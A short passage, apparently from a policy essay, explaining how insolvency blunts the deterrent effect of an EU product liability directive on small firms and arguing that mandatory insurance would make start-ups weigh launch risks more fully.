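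Liability also has less effect on a firm that can't afford to pay for the damage it might do. Suppose a start-up worth €5 million releases a product with a 1 per cent chance of causing €500 million of harm. The expected harm is €5 million, but the firm can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is €50,000. The directive forbids countries to cap what a maker owes, but bankruptcy limits what the maker can pay. Countries may set up funds to compensate the victims of insolvent firms, but these don't make the firms more careful. The directive doesn't require makers to carry insurance. If it did, a start-up like this would have to consider more of the risk before launch, because an insurer would charge for that risk or refuse to cover it.
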